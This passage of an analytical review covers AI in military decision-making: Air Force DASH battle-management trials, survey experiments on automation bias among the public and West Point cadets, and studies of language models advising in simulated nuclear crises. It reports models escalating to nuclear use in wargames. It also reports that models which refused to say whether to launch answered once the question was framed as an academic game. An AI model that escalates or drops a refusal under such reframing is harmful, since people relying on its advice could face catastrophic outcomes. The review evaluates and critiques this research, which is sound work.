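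The number of plans a tool produces is a poor measure of its success. If machines are as accurate as people and produce 30 times as many plans, they also produce about 30 times as many bad ones. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley mentions one algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 solutions would be unusable, and checking all 6,000 at ten seconds each would take a person almost 17 hours. The two tools also ranked their solutions, so a crew could look only at the first few. A better measure would therefore be how often the top-ranked plan works.

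### The best machine against typical crews

In the third experiment, held in September 2025, American, British and Canadian operators and seven development teams worked on broader problems. They had to plan an air strike, redirect aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigate a strange radio signal and protect a Navy ship that was adrift. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute, and that the organisers judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

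In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, then had an hour to solve the problems under pressure. Unlike the best software, people forgot or misremembered some of the material.

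The problems were new to the software too, so this was partly a fair test of which side could handle new material faster. But the winning company had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The program's time of under a minute does not seem to include this work. In a real headquarters, someone would have to repeat the work whenever the guidance or the weapons changed. The crews also had to use unclassified approximations of the systems and data they knew.

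Choosing the best of seven tools exaggerates its advantage as well. Suppose that all seven were equally good, each producing viable plans 80% of the time, and that the organisers scored 30 plans from each. Chance alone would spread the scores with a standard deviation of:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 7 percentage points

The highest of the seven scores would then average about 90%, and the same tool would probably score lower on the next set of problems. This much luck cannot explain a gap between 48% and 97%, but it is a reason to want the scores of the other six tools and the best human crew, none of which seem to be public.

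The organisers also decided what counted as viable. A viable plan could work but is not necessarily the best one available. The Air Force has not said whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or how often two judges agreed. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

Nor do the percentages show how often a commander would end up with a bad plan. If a crew offers three plans and each has an independent 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is:

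1 − 0.52³ ≈ 86%

A commander who can recognise the good plan is therefore much better off than the 48% suggests. If the software offers ten plans that are each 97% likely to be viable, the chance that all ten are is:

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%

About a quarter of such sets would contain at least one plan that doesn't work. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a crew or program that misunderstands a weapon will probably misuse it in every plan. Even so, how much either source helps depends on how well someone checks the plans. The most useful trial would compare crews using the software with equally experienced crews working without it, and score the plan each crew finally chose. The second experiment compared people working with and without the tools, but the published results include little about their final choices.

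Ohlund said that none of the tools in the third experiment was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Organisers had to add bad weather by hand, although weather had caused errors in the second experiment.

### The trials of 2026

The Air Force continued the series in May 2026 with MASH, a two-week experiment that combined tools from earlier rounds (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way but early trends showed a significant gain in speed. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that another DASH experiment in July put a Space Force member in charge of a mixed crew and collected data on operators' workload. There seem to be no public accuracy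 figures from either trial, and no full report on the 2025 experiments.

### What made these tasks easier than a campaign

Everyone in the F-15 trial agreed on the aim of shooting down Red aircraft without losing Blue ones. Each fight ended within minutes, and the pilots could learn from the result before the next one. The DASH crews received their commander's aims in writing, along with tables giving the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a particular target. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the organisers had already supplied much of the judgement and some of the prediction. Real staffs often have to work out both for themselves, and in Afghanistan the American goal kept changing.

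The opponents were also easier to deal with than a real enemy. The Red aircraft's capabilities stayed the same throughout the F-15 trial, whereas an enemy who kept losing would look for ways to jam the network or feed it false tracks. RAND's model engagement contained nine military aircraft and no airliners, so the pilot did not have to tell one from the other, as the crew of the Vincennes did. A similar trial could include civilian aircraft, decoys and outdated records, and count mistaken attacks as well as kills. Delayed effects, such as a strike turning a village against the force that carried it out, would be much harder to include in a two-week exercise.

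RAND suggested applying its method to stability operations, where the aims are less clear than in air combat. Its later study *Networked forces in stability operations* (2007) compared three units that served in northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005: the 101st Airborne Division, which had few digital communications, and two Stryker brigades, which had many. The division had several times as many soldiers as either brigade, and it left in early 2004, months before insurgents overran much of Mosul, the region's main city. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore make the digital network look harmful even if it had helped. The study also had no single measure as clear as the kill ratio, because attack counts are ambiguous, as Connable found in other counterinsurgencies.

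## Experiments on whether people trust machine advice too much or too little

The Air Force has not published how often crews in its DASH trials accepted an unworkable plan. Survey experiments can measure how often people accept bad advice, because the researchers control when the advice is wrong. Two such experiments used the same task, identifying aircraft as friendly or enemy, to study automation bias (trusting a machine too much) and algorithm aversion (trusting it too little). Other researchers have tested the advice itself by asking language models what a state should do in a nuclear crisis.

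### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to recognise aircraft by their wings and tails and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. After most answers, a supposed teammate gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The survey described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

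People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. When the advice came from an AI, they estimated that people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing an answer, compared with 25% for people in the middle and 16% for people with the highest scores. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. On this view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little think they understand it, and people who know a lot know its limits.

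The curve counts all changed answers, whether the change was right or wrong. Another result from the survey supports the theory more directly. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes made on the AI's advice were correct for those with little background in AI, and nearly 70% for those with a lot. But few people scored near the top of the index. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale that ran to 0.86, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

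The survey also can't show how much trust would have been right. Even the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong about half the time, which is no better than chance when choosing between friend and enemy. It was sensible for someone who believed the description to follow the advice, but doing so didn't help them.

RealKM (2025) summarises two studies, of 240 and 452 people, in which participants used AI to solve logic problems from a law school admission test. The usual Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident about their scores but estimated them less accurately.

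### West Point cadets and the public

Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same survey in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared these 236 cadets with 702 earlier respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's answer against a guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
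| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted estimate for following wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the second and third rows seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so the expected number of such rounds for the public is:

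702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

This is close to the 1,592 in the table. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. Dividing by only the rounds with wrong advice gives about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, almost the same as the adjusted estimates. Those come from a statistical model that used only rounds with wrong advice and accounted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The adjusted figures are therefore higher mainly because they exclude the rounds with correct advice, and they are a better measure of how often people follow a machine that is wrong. Their 95% ranges, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, do not overlap.

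The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. If half of the advice was correct, both groups "rejected" about 90% of it. But the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so the 90% seems to include everyone who was right in the first place and had nothing to change. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, and nobody who agreed with the AI then changed their mind, 100 rounds with correct advice would break down roughly like this:

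| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Already right | 52 | 77 |
| Wrong, and changed to the right answer | 10 | 11 |
| Wrong, and kept the wrong answer | 38 | 12 |
| Share of wrong answers kept | 79% | 52% |

On these assumptions, the cadets were much more willing than the public to accept a correction, although the published rates of aversion are nearly identical. The estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. If time pressure cut the cadets' accuracy to 60%, they would have kept more than 70% of their wrong answers. Some of those who kept a wrong answer may also have done so because they felt sure of what they had seen, rather than because they distrusted the machine.

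### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better judges of machine advice. They have good evidence that the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but their explanation is less certain. The cadets scored much higher on background in AI, yet that background did not predict who in the study followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the public in ways unrelated to training. They were mostly men, they had volunteered from a single course for a small amount of credit, and they may have taken a task about enemy aircraft more seriously. The public had answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

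The cadets responded more than the public to information about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group. The experiment may therefore have measured responses to advice in general more than responses to machines.

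Participants in both surveys were in no danger, and their mistakes killed nobody. The Vincennes and Patriot crews made their decisions believing they were under attack, which might make people either more careful or more dependent on the machine. The surveys also tested responses only to wrong advice, not to missing warnings, such as the alert that reviewers of the Minab school may have expected from Maven. An experiment on missing warnings would need rounds in which the machine usually gives a warning but sometimes fails to.

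### Why people check accurate systems less

In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who checks a good system a hundred times and finds two mistakes learns that checking is mostly wasted effort. Users of a more accurate system also get less practice at finding mistakes, because it makes fewer of them.

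Such a system can still be safer overall. With invented numbers, the results for 1,000 recommendations might be:

| Accuracy of the system | Wrong recommendations | Share that users catch | Wrong recommendations they act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 98% | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 0% | 5 |

Raising the machine's accuracy from 90% to 98% removes four-fifths of its errors but hardly reduces the number that people act on. At 99.5%, people do better than before, even though they no longer catch any of its errors.

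Checking less is reasonable if the system is equally reliable everywhere and its mistakes do little harm. But a system that is right 99% of the time in clear weather and 79% of the time in storms will average 98% if storms account for 5% of its work. Users who learned to trust it in clear weather will then be least prepared to check it in storms, when it is wrong most often. They may also check a recommendation to bomb a building no more carefully than one to move a truck.

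### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy for too much trust is to let people see the machine fail during training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants ran a simulated process-control plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program fail in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were still at risk of following a wrong one.

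Holding people accountable can also reduce errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions followed fewer wrong directions from the automation and missed fewer events that it had not reported. It matters what people are accountable for, because an officer who has to answer mainly for the number of targets processed has a reason to check less.

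Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested programs that made users decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it or ask to see it. People relied less on wrong advice with these programs than with ones that only showed a recommendation and an explanation, but they liked them less. Headquarters staff who are short of time might switch them off. A later review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, also favours designs that encourage independent checking, and warns that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

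The aircraft surveys included one of these safeguards, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. An analyst who opens a satellite image with a box already drawn around an object labelled "launcher" has no earlier answer to stick to. The 8% and 18% figures may therefore understate how often people would follow wrong advice from a system that shows its answer first.

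None of the three experiments involved military targeting. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that armed forces should train users' practical judgement, because no rule can list everything that might make an attack wrong. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test a training course. West Point could test one by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a class and, several months later, comparing how both halves respond to right, wrong and missing advice.

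### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike aircraft identification, a crisis between nuclear powers may have no correct answer. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Developers have since replaced all of these models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

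Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model to see whether an ordinary user could restrain it. Reducing the randomness of its output almost to zero lowered the average escalation score by 48%. Prompting it to consider ways to de-escalate before it acted lowered the score by 57%, and nuclear attacks stopped. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But they ran only ten simulations for each setting and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well.

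*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents occasionally made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

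In 95% of the 21 games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the 7% is one case and the 14% is two. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, an accident turned a lesser action into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also stresses this point.

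No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

### How much the game itself encouraged escalation

Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that reports of such experiments have called the models "bloodthirsty". The rules of Payne's game explain some of the models' behaviour. Each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules gave no points for cities left standing or for a negotiated peace. In some scenarios, the attacking side was also told that its opportunity might not come again. A human player who wanted to win might have used nuclear weapons too, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

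But the rules do not explain why the models behaved so differently. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time to the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games against those models. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure. Even so, a military that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it might behave in games with one.

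### The same question asked five times

A much larger study found that models recommended nuclear use far less often. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were more common, and the share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23%.

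One reason for the gap between the two studies is that a game offers many chances to use a weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%

This is half of Payne's 95%. The rest probably comes from the rewards in his game and from each side's moves provoking the other.

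The models' answers in Jensen's study depended on details that a staff officer might not think about. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. The rate rose by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of a fictional conflict and changed only the language of the prompt. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several had refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic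 game.

Repeating a question could also change the answer. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. More consistent models were not necessarily safer, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

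These studies show that a model's advice can change with the scenario, the wording and chance, and that is a good reason to test any system before a headquarters relies on it. They cannot show how often such advice would lead to a worse decision. The models in Payne's study acted as leaders, and those in Jensen's chose from a fixed list, whereas a real staff could question a model, ask for alternatives or ignore it. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation, and across all topics they mostly proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them.

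A model that drafted courses of action could also influence a decision by leaving options out, for example if it never included a concession, like the models in Payne's games. To measure a model's influence, researchers would have to give its advice to experienced officers, ask a similar group to decide without it, and compare the decisions. None of these simulations did so. The officers receiving advice would also need to see several answers to the same question, because a single answer would not show them that the next might be different.
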